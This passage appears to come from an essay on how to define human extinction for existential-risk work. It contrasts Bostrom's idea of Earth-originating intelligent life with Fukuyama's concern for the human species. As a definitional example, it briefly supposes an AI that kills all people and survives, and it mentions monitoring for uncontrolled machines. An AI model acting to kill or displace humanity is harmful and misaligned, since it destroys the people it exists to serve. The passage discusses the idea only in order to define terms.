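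Even the narrow definition leaves one question about values open. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, so the species *Homo sapiens* could disappear without what he calls human extinction. If people gradually and willingly changed themselves until they were no longer the same species, Fukuyama might consider the result a catastrophe and Bostrom a success. If an AI killed everyone and survived, some form of intelligent life from Earth would still exist. Defining extinction as the death of everyone, with no descendants of any kind, avoids both difficulties. It would let monitors look for engineered germs and uncontrolled machines without first deciding whether radical life extension is desirable.
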